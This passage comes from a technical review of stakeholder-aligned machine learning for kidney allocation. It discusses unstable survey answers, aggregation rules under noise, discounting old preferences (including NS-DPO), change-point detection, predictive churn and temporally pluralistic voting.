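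Four of the 20 interviewees changed their mind about whether a feature was relevant while they were discussing it. Two of them changed their mind about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had dismissed working hours but returned to them in the second comparison as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This person gave a new argument, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the change. A survey would have missed that argument because it would have recorded only which patient the person chose.

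Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients could change their choice. Missing information can also make answers unstable. If the description leaves out the age of a patient's children, someone may imagine toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, and answer differently even though their values haven't changed.

People also gave different reasons for caring about waiting time. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, others thought about the time spent suffering on dialysis, and others felt that whoever had waited longest should go first. The interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, and several counted waiting time only once it reached that range. If better dialysis doubled life expectancy, these people would have good reason to change their choices, while those who cared about the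 order of the queue wouldn't. A developer who has only the fitted weight on waiting time can't tell which of them to ask again.

Half of the participants used such thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter, so that two children counted no more than one. Others ignored small differences, or considered a second feature only when the patients were close on the first. A weighted sum can only approximate a rule with thresholds, and the approximation depends on which random pairs the person saw. The fitted weights can therefore change between sessions while the rule stays the same, which is another reason to be careful with models from single sessions.

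Stated reasons can also be unreliable. Many participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights, and many confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. People can also invent a reason after choosing. Keswani and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they can't tell whether the four changes of mind lasted. The questioning may also have caused some of those changes.

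One proposal is to add short interviews to surveys, since interviewing everyone at length would be expensive. A developer could limit the cost by asking for an explanation only when someone's answer to a repeated question changes, then asking the question again a few weeks later. If the respondent gives the new answer again for the same reason, they have probably changed their mind.

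## What unstable answers do to the combined result

When a hospital pools hundreds of answers, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so it may not need to know which respondents wavered. Boerstler and colleagues note that crowdsourcing researchers usually rely on pooling to smooth over individual instability. This can work for a shared policy if errors are equally common in both directions and people make them independently. It doesn't help a surgeon who wants a decision aid based on her own values.

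Suppose a share $m$ of stakeholders prefers patient A to patient B, and each person gives the opposite of her real preference with probability $e$. A's share of the answers is then

$$(1-e)m + e(1-m) = e + (1-2e)m.$$

If 60% of stakeholders prefer A and 10% of answers flip, A gets 58% of the answers. On average, A keeps its majority at any flip rate below 50%. But the margin shrinks, so the hospital has to survey more people to have the same confidence in the result.

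| Flip rate | Answers for A when 60% prefer A | Sample needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 56% | 2.9 times |
| 30% | 54% | 6.5 times |
| 40% | 52% | 26 times |

A small committee has too few members for their errors to cancel reliably. If five doctors prefer A by three to two and each answer flips 10% of the time, B wins 22% of the time. With 1,000 stakeholders split 600 to 400, the same flip rate would almost never change the winner.

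### When one side wavers more

If people on one side flip their answers more often than people on the other, these errors can reverse the majority. A person who flips with probability $e$ adds an average of $1-2e$ votes to her side's lead, so people who flip more often have less influence.

Unstable answers can reverse a majority preference, as with the three patients from earlier, whom 60% of stakeholders rank A-B-C and 40% rank B-C-A. Under the weights used before, the larger group sees A and B as fairly close and picks A over B only 65% of the time. The smaller group feels more strongly and picks B 77% of the time. A therefore gets about 48% of the answers, although 60% of stakeholders prefer A.

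Surveying more people would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong majority. Asking each person several times and counting their more frequent answer helps, but in this example the hospital would have to ask everyone nine times before A regained a majority, with 50.7%. These flip rates are higher than the averages in the kidney studies, but a smaller imbalance between them can reverse a narrower majority.

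The 48% is arguably fair if the larger group wavers because its members care less about this choice, but not if they are just tired. Because of the scale problem, the answers alone can't show which is true.

Errors also don't cancel out when many people make the same one. Suppose a news story about orphaned children leads a fifth of A's supporters to choose B that week. A's support falls from 60% to 48%. Recruiting more people that week wouldn't correct the error, but spreading the survey over several months would.

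### How much drift each rule can absorb

Drift is harder to average out than random noise because it can permanently shift many people's preferences in the same direction. Whether it changes the winner depends on the aggregation rule and on how close the stakeholders' preferences already are to the point where the result under that rule would change.

If a share $s$ of stakeholders ranks the patients A-B-C and the rest rank them B-C-A, A's average Borda score is $2s$ and B's is $2-s$. A wins the Borda count only when $s$ is above two thirds, but wins a majority vote when $s$ is above one half.

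| Share ranking A first | Majority winner | Borda winner | Borda scores, A v. B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | B | B | 0.90 v. 1.55 |
| 55% | A | B | 1.10 v. 1.45 |
| 60% | A | B | 1.20 v. 1.40 |
| 65% | A | B | 1.30 v. 1.35 |
| 70% | A | A | 1.40 v. 1.30 |

At 60%, a drift of 7 points towards the life-years view changes only the Borda winner, while a drift of just over 10 points the other way changes only the majority winner. So neither rule is more stable in general.

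Near a tipping point, the result can change without any drift. If the true share is 65% and a hospital surveys a fresh sample of 100 people each year, the Borda count will pick A in more than a third of the years and B in the rest. Majority rule will almost always pick A.

### Voting with imperfect predictions

The researchers who built the food-donation system described earlier had to choose a voting rule knowing that their models mispredicted about one comparison in ten. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones.

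The analysis assumes that each voter has her own true ranking and that the learned model predicts a randomly distorted version of it. The distortion follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. Predictions are nearly perfect when $\phi$ is close to 0 and nearly random when it is close to 1. Options next to each other in the true ranking change places more often than options far apart.

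Kahng and colleagues prove that if one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap has to be larger when the models are less accurate. The result is useful for ranking hundreds of food pantries, where average scores can differ by dozens of points, but it offers no practical guarantee for ranking three patients when B leads A by 0.2.

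Their second theorem concerns rules that follow the majority contests whenever these produce a consistent order. For any amount of Mallows noise, the researchers construct an electorate with clear majorities in which such a rule will probably return the wrong order. In their construction, as in the three-patient example, a majority ranks one option first, and everyone else ranks it last but agrees with the majority on the order of the others.

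At $\phi = 0.5$, the predictions reverse A and B a third of the time for the larger group, which ranks them next to each other, but only 24% of the time for the smaller group, which ranks C between them. The majority's preference is therefore harder to predict, and A's support falls from 60% to 49.5%.

B still wins the Borda count, by 1.17 points to 1.09. With three options, this kind of noise moves every expected score towards 1 by the same proportion. A first place is worth 1.43 points on average instead of 2, a last place 0.57 instead of 0, and a middle place still 1. The noise therefore can't change the order of the expected scores, and A still needs two thirds of the voters to win.

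The second theorem proves that such electorates exist, but not that they are common. $\phi = 0.5$ is also a lot of noise. If the predictions reversed the order of neighbouring patients only 10% of the time, A would keep about 55% support, and errors would reverse only majorities smaller than about 54.5%.

*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) gives another reason not to dismiss majority-based rules. In its simulated elections, voters' rankings scattered around one shared ranking. The two most robust rules were the Borda count and Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Kahng and colleagues' negative theorem covers Copeland's method. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, was the least robust. Reversing some of the votes to create two opposed groups made winners less robust. The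 Borda count's advantage over Copeland's method therefore seems to matter mainly in divided electorates.

Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations, with 100 voters and 40 options, but tested only the Borda count. The probability of ranking two options in the wrong order fell quickly as the true gap between their scores grew, including when the voters came from two groups with opposite views.

Their theorems assume the same $\phi$ for every voter, and the Borda count loses its protection without that assumption. Suppose 70% of stakeholders rank A first, so A should beat B by 1.4 points to 1.3. If the models predict the other 30% perfectly but reverse neighbouring patients in the larger group's rankings one time in six, A's score drops to 1.24 and B wins. Unequal noise seems likely in practice, since Keswani and colleagues found prediction errors up to 16 percentage points higher for the least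 stable people.

### A majority of 52.9%

In Boerstler and colleagues' most evenly split case, the first patient, who would gain fewer years but had a dependant, got 52.9% of the answers. The researchers say that people's instability on this case makes it hard to be certain that this patient is the dominant choice. (They put the instability at 14.6%, but their reported stability of 86.4% implies 13.6%.)

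The first patient's lead is uncertain, mostly because only 52 people answered. With the differences between people estimated from the published stability figures, the 95% confidence interval for that patient's support is about 42% to 64%. Each person judged the case about 18 times, so most of the inconsistency in individual answers averaged out. What remains accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the estimate, and the rest comes from which 52 people took part.

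A larger survey could measure the average more precisely. Researchers would need about 1,100 people answering once, or about 700 answering 18 times each, to distinguish 52.9% from an even split. For this purpose, recruiting new respondents is a much better use of money than repeating questions.

Even if the average flip rate is known precisely, the true majority could differ from the observed one. If everyone had a flip rate of 13.6%, an observed 52.9% support for the first patient would mean that about 54% of people really preferred that patient. But if only 48% preferred the first patient and flipped 9% of the time, while the other 52% preferred the second and flipped 18% of the time, the observed support and average flip rate would be about the same.

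Researchers could rule this out by counting only each person's more frequent answer, but Boerstler and colleagues do not report that count. Counting this way would give someone who picks the first patient 11 times out of 20 the same influence as someone who always does. Averaging all answers would give the person with the 11-to-9 split very little influence. A hospital would have to decide which of these two methods it will use to measure majority support, preferably before seeing the results.

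### Giving the model a stability score

Sheraz and colleagues, whose paper gave stakeholder-aligned machine learning its name, tried to use stability to improve predictions. They compared three kinds of model. The individual version fits a separate model to each participant and averages the accuracies. The group version fits one model to all participants, and the stability version is the group model with an added measure of how consistently each participant answered repeated cases. They trained each version in three ways, using random forests, XGBoost (which also combines decision trees), and a small neural network.

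Their two datasets appear to come from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. The surveys use the same patient features and schedule, the participant numbers nearly match (30 and 80, compared with 30 and 82 recruited), and two researchers worked on both papers. The results therefore come from a second analysis of the same people and are not independent evidence.

| Accuracy on held-out answers | Individual | Group | Group with stability | Change from adding stability |
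|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, XGBoost | 91.93% | 91.53% | 91.74% | +0.21 |
| Dataset 1, random forest | 91.49% | 90.04% | 89.94% | −0.10 |
| Dataset 1, neural network | 91.73% | 90.12% | 90.30% | +0.18 |
| Dataset 2, XGBoost | 89.85% | 90.88% | 90.92% | +0.04 |
| Dataset 2, random forest | 89.27% | 88.94% | 89.07% | +0.13 |
| Dataset 2, neural network | 88.82% | 86.98% | 86.32% | −0.66 |

Sheraz and colleagues call these results somewhat mixed but still see a potential benefit from stable preferences. That interpretation is generous, because adding stability helped slightly in four comparisons and hurt in two, and the largest change was a loss. Even if all 80 participants in the second dataset had answered every question, there would be only 9,600 held-out answers, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than most of the changes.

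There was little reason to expect a large gain, because a stability score can show that a person is hard to predict but not which patient she will choose. The score could be more useful for deciding how much confidence to place in a prediction, or when a system should ask the person instead of relying on its model of her.

The paper also concludes that individual models consistently outperformed the others. They did in five of the six comparisons, but with XGBoost on the second dataset they were about a point less accurate than both group versions. The researchers report that difference as highly significant too, and count it in favour of the individual models even though the group versions were more accurate.

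Sheraz and colleagues also looked for the score at which a participant becomes stable, and found cut-offs of 0.63 for the first dataset and 0.66 for the second. Coin-flipping produces scores close to these. Over ten presentations of one case, as in Boerstler and colleagues' first study, someone flipping a fair coin has an average response stability of 0.62 and reaches 0.63 about a third of the time. Over 20 presentations, as in the second study, she reaches 0.66 about 12% of the time. The cut-offs are even weaker if the score is an average over all six repeated cases, because someone who flips a coin on the three hard cases and never changes her answer on the three easy ones would score about 0.8.

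The paper's score may not be response stability, however. One of its examples is a participant with a stability of 0.2, but response stability can't be lower than 0.5. The score could instead be the share of answers that favor one particular patient. In that case, someone with a score of 0.2 is as stable as someone with 0.8, and a cut-off of 0.63 would remove people for firmly preferring the other patient.

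### Leaving out people who waver

If a developer drops unstable respondents so that only firm preferences count, the majority can reverse. Suppose 60 of 100 stakeholders prefer A and 40 prefer B, and half of A's supporters waver but only a tenth of B's do. Without the people who waver, B wins by 36 to 30.

Strictly filtering people by the stability of their answers would leave few of them. Requiring perfect stability would leave five of the 52 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, and requiring above-median stability on both of Keswani and colleagues' measures would leave 147 of 404. People who abandon a survey before giving enough answers to measure their stability already have no say in the combined result.

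A filter based on repeated answers may remove some of the people who thought hardest, since Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more features were less stable, even after accounting for how close each case was. If their regression uses entropy as they define it, someone who weighs four features equally should be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who weighs two. Some of the people removed may have clicked at random, but the filter would also remove the 55 participants whose fitted models stayed fairly stable.

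Giving unstable people less weight is a milder version of the same policy, and it penalises them twice because wavering already reduces their influence. In the earlier example where A gets 48% of the answers, weighting each person by $1-2e$ would cut A's share to 42%.

A developer could instead correct for the lost influence by estimating each group's flip rate $e$ from repeated questions and dividing the group's observed lead by $1-2e$. In theory, this recovers A's 60%. For the larger group, which flips 35% of the time, the correction also multiplies the sampling error by more than three, so it requires a large sample and a good estimate of the flip rate. It can't be used for people who answer completely at random, because $1-2e$ is then zero.

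Excluding someone is easiest to justify when there is separate evidence that they weren't paying attention, such as a failed attention check. Inconsistent answers on a close case aren't evidence of that kind. Elections count people's votes without requiring proof that they would vote the same way next week.

Keswani and colleagues suggest another approach for people who may be weighing many considerations each time they answer. Developers could keep these people's current preferences in the system and show them where they gave conflicting answers to the same case. People could then say which answer they stand by, or that they are undecided. Some might pick an answer just to appear consistent, so it would be worth asking them again later.

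## Updating the objective without making it erratic

Suppose a hospital asks 100 of its stakeholders every month to choose between patients A and B, and updates its allocation system with their answers. If the system uses only the newest answers, its objective follows sampling noise as well as real changes of opinion. If it pools all the answers ever collected, the objective barely changes, but it may reflect what people thought years ago. The hospital wants the objective to follow changes in stakeholders' preferences quickly (responsiveness) and the system to treat the same case the same way at different times (consistency), but most ways of increasing one reduce the other.

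### How fast to forget

A common compromise is an exponentially weighted average, in which each month's votes count for a little less than the next month's. If $v_t$ is A's share of the votes in month $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the estimate of A's support is

$$\hat m_t = \gamma\,\hat m_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,v_t.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the newest month gets 10% of the weight, the month before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

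The estimate has two kinds of error. The first is lag. The votes in the average are $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ months old on average, so if support moves by $\delta$ points a month, the estimate trails the truth by $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ points. The second is sampling error. When opinion is nearly even, the share in one month's 100 votes has a standard error of 5 points. Averaging over months multiplies this by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which works out at $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)}$. The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. If support drifts by 0.1 points a month, the results are:

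| Discount factor | Average age of a vote | Lag error | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 months | 0.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.90 | 9 months | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.95 | 19 months | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |

Of these three, 0.9 is the best. The best factor overall satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

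where $\sigma$ is the sampling error of a single month. For slow drift, this gives $1-\gamma \approx (2\delta/\sigma)^{2/3}$, so the faster opinion moves, the faster the hospital should forget.

| Drift per month | Best discount factor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.975 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 points | 0.89 | 1.5 points |
| 1 point | 0.60 | 2.9 points |

A hospital with more respondents should also discount older votes faster, because it needs fewer months of votes to average out the noise. With 1,000 votes a month and a drift of 0.1 points, the best factor falls to about 0.78.

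The hospital doesn't know the speed of drift, though, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the hospital prepares for a drift of 1 point a month and the true figure is 0.01, its error is 2.5 points when it could have been 0.7. If it prepares for 0.01 and the true figure is 1, its estimate ends up 39 points behind.

### Discounting old comparisons in a language model

The same idea works for models with many more parameters than a single vote share. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats a reply's reward as a measure of how much more likely the trained model is to give that reply than the model it started from. Training adjusts the model until these implied rewards explain, under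 the Bradley-Terry formula, the choices in the data.

Ordinary DPO assumes one set of rewards for all the data. If people preferred short replies in 2023 and long ones in 2025, it treats the difference as noise and learns whichever view supplied more of the answers. Son and colleagues instead let the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time. They don't try to estimate the rewards at every past date. They estimate only the current ones, at time $T$, and give older comparisons less say. Each comparison adds

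$$-\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P_T(a_i \text{ over } a_i')$$

to the loss that training minimises, where $t_i$ is the date of the comparison, $a_i$ is the reply the person chose over $a_i'$, and $P_T$ is the probability of that choice under the current rewards. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. At 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps, and 100 steps of data weigh as much together as 20 fresh ones. Developers need a date for every answer, but otherwise the method, NS-DPO (for "non-stationary"), costs no more to run than DPO.

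Son and colleagues split the estimation error into a learning part, which comes from having a finite random sample, and a tracking part, which comes from changing preferences. These correspond to sampling error and lag in the hospital's average. In the researchers' bound on how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one, the learning part grows with $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and the tracking part with $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the two errors do in the vote example when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

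The bound, in simplified form, is

$$\tilde O\!\left(d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $B$ is an upper limit on how far the true parameters move over the whole period. Standard methods for data without drift achieve $n^{-1/2}$. To halve the bound, a developer therefore needs 16 times as much data instead of four times.

The limit $B$ causes the most trouble in practice. The theorem assumes that $B$ is a known constant and uses it to set the discount factor at $1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, but finding out how far preferences have moved is much of the problem. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B$ also grows with the length of the record, and the bound stops shrinking as more years of data come in. The hospital's error likewise stays at 1.5 points however long it runs the survey. The theorem also assumes some data in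 every time step and a model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, which rules out a fully trained language model.

### Drift made in the laboratory

Son and colleagues tested the method on one artificial problem and on three datasets for language models, using a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each dataset had 100 time steps, and the test used preferences from step 101.

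| Data | How the researchers created the drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices among 16 actions | Rotated the true weights between steps 34 and 66 | NS-DPO above 80% accuracy for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97; DPO clearly worse |
| Opinion surveys on global issues | Moved gradually from US answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | NS-DPO above 60%; DPO about 55% |
| General prompts (UltraFeedback) | Switched from one reward model's labels to another's | Gaps of up to 20 points when most labels changed late |
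| Prompts on harmful topics | Switched or blended from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Similar gaps for sudden switches; over 10 points for gradual ones |

(For the gradual switch in the last row, the printed formula has two weights the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would jump to safety, slide back to helpfulness and jump to safety again. It is probably a misprint.)

NS-DPO's advantage over DPO was largest when the change came late, at step 81 of 100, because most of the data then reflected the old preferences and DPO learned those. Including the date of each comparison in the prompt hardly helped. When the labels didn't change at all, NS-DPO did as well as DPO, and the researchers conclude that using it does no harm if the drift is too small to matter. That probably holds for large datasets, but not in general. If opinion had been constant for 100 months, the hospital could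 pool all its votes for a sampling error of 0.5 points. Discounting at 0.95 would raise the error to 0.8 points.

These experiments simulated changes of opinion rather than observing people who changed their minds. In two of the datasets, the "before" and "after" opinions came from different reward models or scores, and in the opinion surveys they came from people in different countries. The researchers kept only survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. For sudden switches in the helpfulness and safety data, they calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. The results show that discounting works when a large and lasting change has certainly happened, but not how often such changes happen.

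### Windows and alarms

A sliding window is a simpler way to forget, giving equal weight to recent answers and none to older ones. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of software agents in changing web environments, gives the usual justification. It treats conditions inside the window as roughly constant and discards older data to reduce the bias from drift.

Under steady drift, a window of $w$ months has exactly the same errors as a discount factor of $\gamma$ if $w = (1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 19-month window. The two differ after a sudden change. If A's support drops overnight from 60% to 40%, the discounted average falls below 50% after seven months and the 19-month window after ten. But by month 19 the window contains no data from before the drop, while the discounted average still gives that data 14% of the weight.

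In Son and colleagues' artificial problem, a window of 33 steps did about as well as discounting but took longer to train. Windows long enough to include conflicting old preferences did worse. Using a window was also more sensitive to a badly chosen window length than NS-DPO was to a badly chosen discount factor.

With a window, the estimate can change when an old month drops out, even if nobody has said anything new. This matters more for patients than for web agents. Suppose a news story pushes A's support up by 20 points for one month. Nineteen months later, that month leaves the window and the estimate drops by a point. In a close case, a patient could lose her place because of that drop.

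The hospital could wait for evidence of a change instead of always forgetting at the same rate. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detecting a change from deciding how to respond to it. It mentions CUSUM, a classical detection method that takes how far each month's result lies from the old level, subtracts a small allowance, and adds up these differences, raising an alarm when the sum passes a limit. With an allowance of 2.5 points and a limit of 25, the hospital would get a false alarm about once in 470 months. It would detect a sudden shift of 5 points after about ten months on average, and one of 10 points after about four.

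Slow drift is much harder to catch this way. If support moved by 0.1 points a month, the sum would take about 47 months to pass the limit, ignoring sampling error, and by then support would have moved nearly 5 points. Discounting at 0.9 would have kept the estimate within about a point of actual support.

After an alarm, the hospital still has to decide what to do with its old data. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that when changes are abrupt, learning again from scratch only after a detected change earns more reward than doing so on a fixed schedule. That method detects changes from the reward its agent collects, but a kidney system has no such signal, because nothing in the hospital's records goes down when stakeholders stop agreeing with the rule. The hospital would have to detect the change from new survey answers. If it then threw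 away the old answers, its first new estimate would rest on 100 votes and have a sampling error of 5 points, so the objective would be least reliable just after the restart.

### Treating change as noise

If people's answers vary but their preferences don't, the hospital should keep the old data and correct for the errors. Keswani and colleagues draw this distinction in their kidney study, where they think reweighting may suit legitimate changes of preference and noise-robust training may suit random variation. Son and colleagues compare their bound with one for a noise-robust version of DPO. That bound also shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ and also requires a number that developers rarely have, in this case the frequency of wrong answers.

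Either method can do damage when used on the wrong problem. Suppose everyone prefers A for 80 months and B for the next 20. A noise-robust method set to expect 20% wrong answers would treat all the B answers as errors and estimate that everyone has always preferred A. Plain pooling would at least have reduced A's support to 80%. If the hospital discounts answers that were only noisy, it loses useful data and makes the objective less steady. To choose between the methods, the hospital needs to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

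### The search for real drift

More recent work comes close to testing these methods on real changes of preference. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds time weights to DPO, but only across the turns of one conversation, where the problem is that the model relies too heavily on what the user said earlier. When the system in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* detects a later event that may be related to a chatbot's answer, it asks the user to reassess that answer. These reassessments could be useful data, but the paper doesn't propose a way to train on them.

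*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses what may be the best natural source, the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Many of the models are fixed versions that people judged for many months, so a change in the votes can't come from a change in the model, though it could come from a change in who visits. Discounting also wouldn't detect every change in standards. If visitors become equally strict about all models, every score falls by the same amount, which leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the Bradley-Terry probabilities, unchanged. The change would appear only in how often visitors click the website's "both are bad" button.

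Commercial models may already favour recent opinion without any special method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with successive waves of opinion surveys and found that both matched the latest wave best. The paper suggests this is because most of the people who rate answers during training are contemporaries. This helps at release, but a model that isn't retrained will fall behind as fast as opinion changes.

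No one seems to have tested discounting on people who really changed their minds. A researcher could run a modest test with Keswani and colleagues' data by training models of each participant on the first four sessions with several discount factors, then checking which factor gives the best predictions for the fifth. If the best factor is 1, there was no drift worth following. Two weeks is a short time for moral views to change, but the test would at least show whether discounting helps with the people whose models became less accurate over time.

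### Two like patients, a month apart

The errors discussed so far measure how well the objective matches stakeholders' preferences. The people affected by the system also have an interest in how often the objective changes.

Suppose the March model slightly favours a parent over a childless patient who would live longer, and the parent gets the kidney. In April the same choice arises between two identical patients, but refitting the model has slightly lowered the weight on having children, so the parent doesn't get the kidney. The hospital could give her a change in stakeholders' views as a reason, even if she disagreed with it, but it has no reason to give if the weight fell because different people happened to answer the survey.

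*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines predictive churn as the share of cases on which two successive models give different predictions. In the paper's example, one model is 90% accurate and its successor is 91% accurate. If the new model corrects some of the old model's mistakes and makes no new ones, churn is 1%. If the two models make their mistakes on different cases, churn is 19%. Accuracy rises by one percentage point either way, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would not see the difference.

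Churn can occur without new data. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (Bahri and Jiang, 2021) studies neural networks retrained on identical data. The networks start from random weights and process the data in random order, so they can disagree on individual cases even when they are about equally accurate overall. A patient's place could therefore depend on a random number. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, and points out that a deterministic procedure repeated on the same data has no churn, however inaccurate it is. This is an argument for simple models in allocation. A weighted-sum Bradley-Terry model with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best fit, so refitting it to the same answers gives the same weights.

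Some churn is welcome, so engineers count negative flips separately. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines these as cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This assumes the right answer stays the same, as it does when recognising objects in photographs. In a stakeholder-aligned system, the right answer is what stakeholders prefer, which may have changed. A hospital that tests its new model against stakeholders' answers from last year will count every correctly learned change in preference as a mistake, so it has to test both models on new answers.

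### Ways to limit churn, and what they cost

Developers can penalise a new model for departing from the old one. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) starts by requiring that the new model make no negative flips, meaning errors on inputs the old model got right. It then relaxes this requirement into a penalty, so training partly teaches the new model to imitate the old one's outputs.

In the hospital's case, the penalty turns out to be discounting under another name. Suppose the hospital chooses the estimate $m$ that minimises

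$$(m-v_t)^2 + \lambda\,(m-\hat m_{t-1})^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The solution is $m = (v_t+\lambda \hat m_{t-1})/(1+\lambda)$, which is the exponentially weighted average with $\gamma=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 9 is a discount factor of 0.9, and it brings the same lag of 0.9 points. Larger models don't reduce to such a neat formula, but a penalty that makes a model reluctant to leave its old errors will usually make it reluctant to leave old preferences too.

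*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averages the old and new models' weights instead, and reports up to three times fewer negative flips with no loss of the new model's accuracy. It was tested on classifying texts after developers had added data, so there were no outdated opinions for the new model to retain. Another option is to average the predictions of several models, which evens out the randomness of training without tying the new system to the old one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) notes that the computing power needed for training and running then rises in proportion to the number of models, which is a serious problem for a large language model but trivial for a model with eight weights.

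Smoothing reduces churn in the hospital's monthly vote but doesn't remove it. Suppose stakeholders are split exactly evenly and nobody's view changes. The probability that the leading patient changes from one month to the next is $\arccos(\gamma)/\pi$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is 50% if the hospital uses only the newest votes, 20% with a discount factor of 0.8, 14% with 0.9 and 10% with 0.95. Even at 0.9, the rule would reverse about 1.7 times a year without any change in stakeholders' views.

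A threshold for change is much more effective. The hospital could keep its current rule until the estimated support for the other patient reaches 52%. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even split, the rule would then reverse roughly once in a hundred months. But the system would react late to real changes. If support drifts by 0.1 percentage points a month, the estimate crosses 50% about nine months after true opinion does and reaches 52% about 29 months after, so the system follows a minority for 29 months. If support moved from an even split to a lasting 51.5%, the new majority would wait about 20 months on average for sampling error to push the estimate to 52%. Two hospitals whose stakeholders agree could also follow different rules because they started from different ones.

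Scheduled revision is the simplest method to explain. If the hospital collects votes every month but changes the rule only each January, the expected number of reversals under an even split falls from 1.7 to 0.4 a year. All patients within a year face the same rule, and people can check and contest a new rule before it takes effect. But the objective is out of date for longer, and the lag grows from 0.9 points in January to 2.0 in December. A patient assessed in early January may also still fare differently from one assessed a few days before.

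For organ allocation, an annual revision with a small threshold seems easier to defend than continuous updating, because a lag of a point or two affects only close cases, while monthly reversals affect patients for no reason. The hospital could use a change-point alarm to call an early review if opinion shifts suddenly and by a large amount. Chatbots probably need less protection, since a user who dislikes an updated model's reply can usually ask again. Churn is also harder to measure for chatbots. *FlipGuard* (2024), which tries to stop preference training from making a language model worse at things it did well, notes that the quality of the model's replies is difficult to judge.

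### Serving different groups at different times

All these methods are designed to find one objective that is right at each moment. If 60% of stakeholders want A, 40% want B, and no one changes their mind, majority rule with perfect tracking of preferences picks A every time.

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest judging a system on its whole sequence of decisions. They call a system temporally pluralistic if it reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. Their evaluation uses one function to measure how well each stakeholder has fared so far, a second to choose when to measure, and a third to combine the measurements into one score.

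Their example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends. Suppose three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. The assistant's score is the product of the number of times each friend has eaten her preferred food, and the evaluator takes it after every ten dinners and multiplies the results. Compare two ways of arriving at 12 French and 8 Indian dinners:

- Six French and four Indian dinners in each block of ten give $6^3 \times 4^2 = 3{,}456$ at the first check and $12^3 \times 8^2 = 110{,}592$ at the second.
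- Ten French dinners, followed by two French and eight Indian, give $10^3 \times 0^2 = 0$ at the first check, so the whole sequence scores 0.

An evaluator who checked only at the end would rate the two sequences equally. One who checked after every dinner would score every possible sequence 0, because the first dinner always leaves somebody with nothing. Choosing when to check is therefore a value judgement about how long people should have to wait. Klassen and colleagues leave open both this choice and the choice of formula, and they propose their framework without testing it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), drawing on their work, adds that a mix of responses may be pluralistic at one time but not at another. If one of the French supporters comes to prefer Indian food, the fair shares change from 60:40 to 40:60, so the assistant still has to track preference drift.

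The restaurant example comes from *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020), which presents voting rules that take past decisions into account. Perpetual Consensus, the rule that did best on Lackner's fairness tests, starts each voter with a weight of 1. Each week the option with the most total weight wins. Its supporters together lose weight equal to the number of voters, here 5, and then everyone's weight rises by 1. Voters whose weight is zero or negative aren't counted that week.

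| Week | Weight of each French supporter | Weight of each Indian supporter | Total, French v. Indian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 v. 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 v. 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 v. 1 | French |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 v. 3 | Indian |
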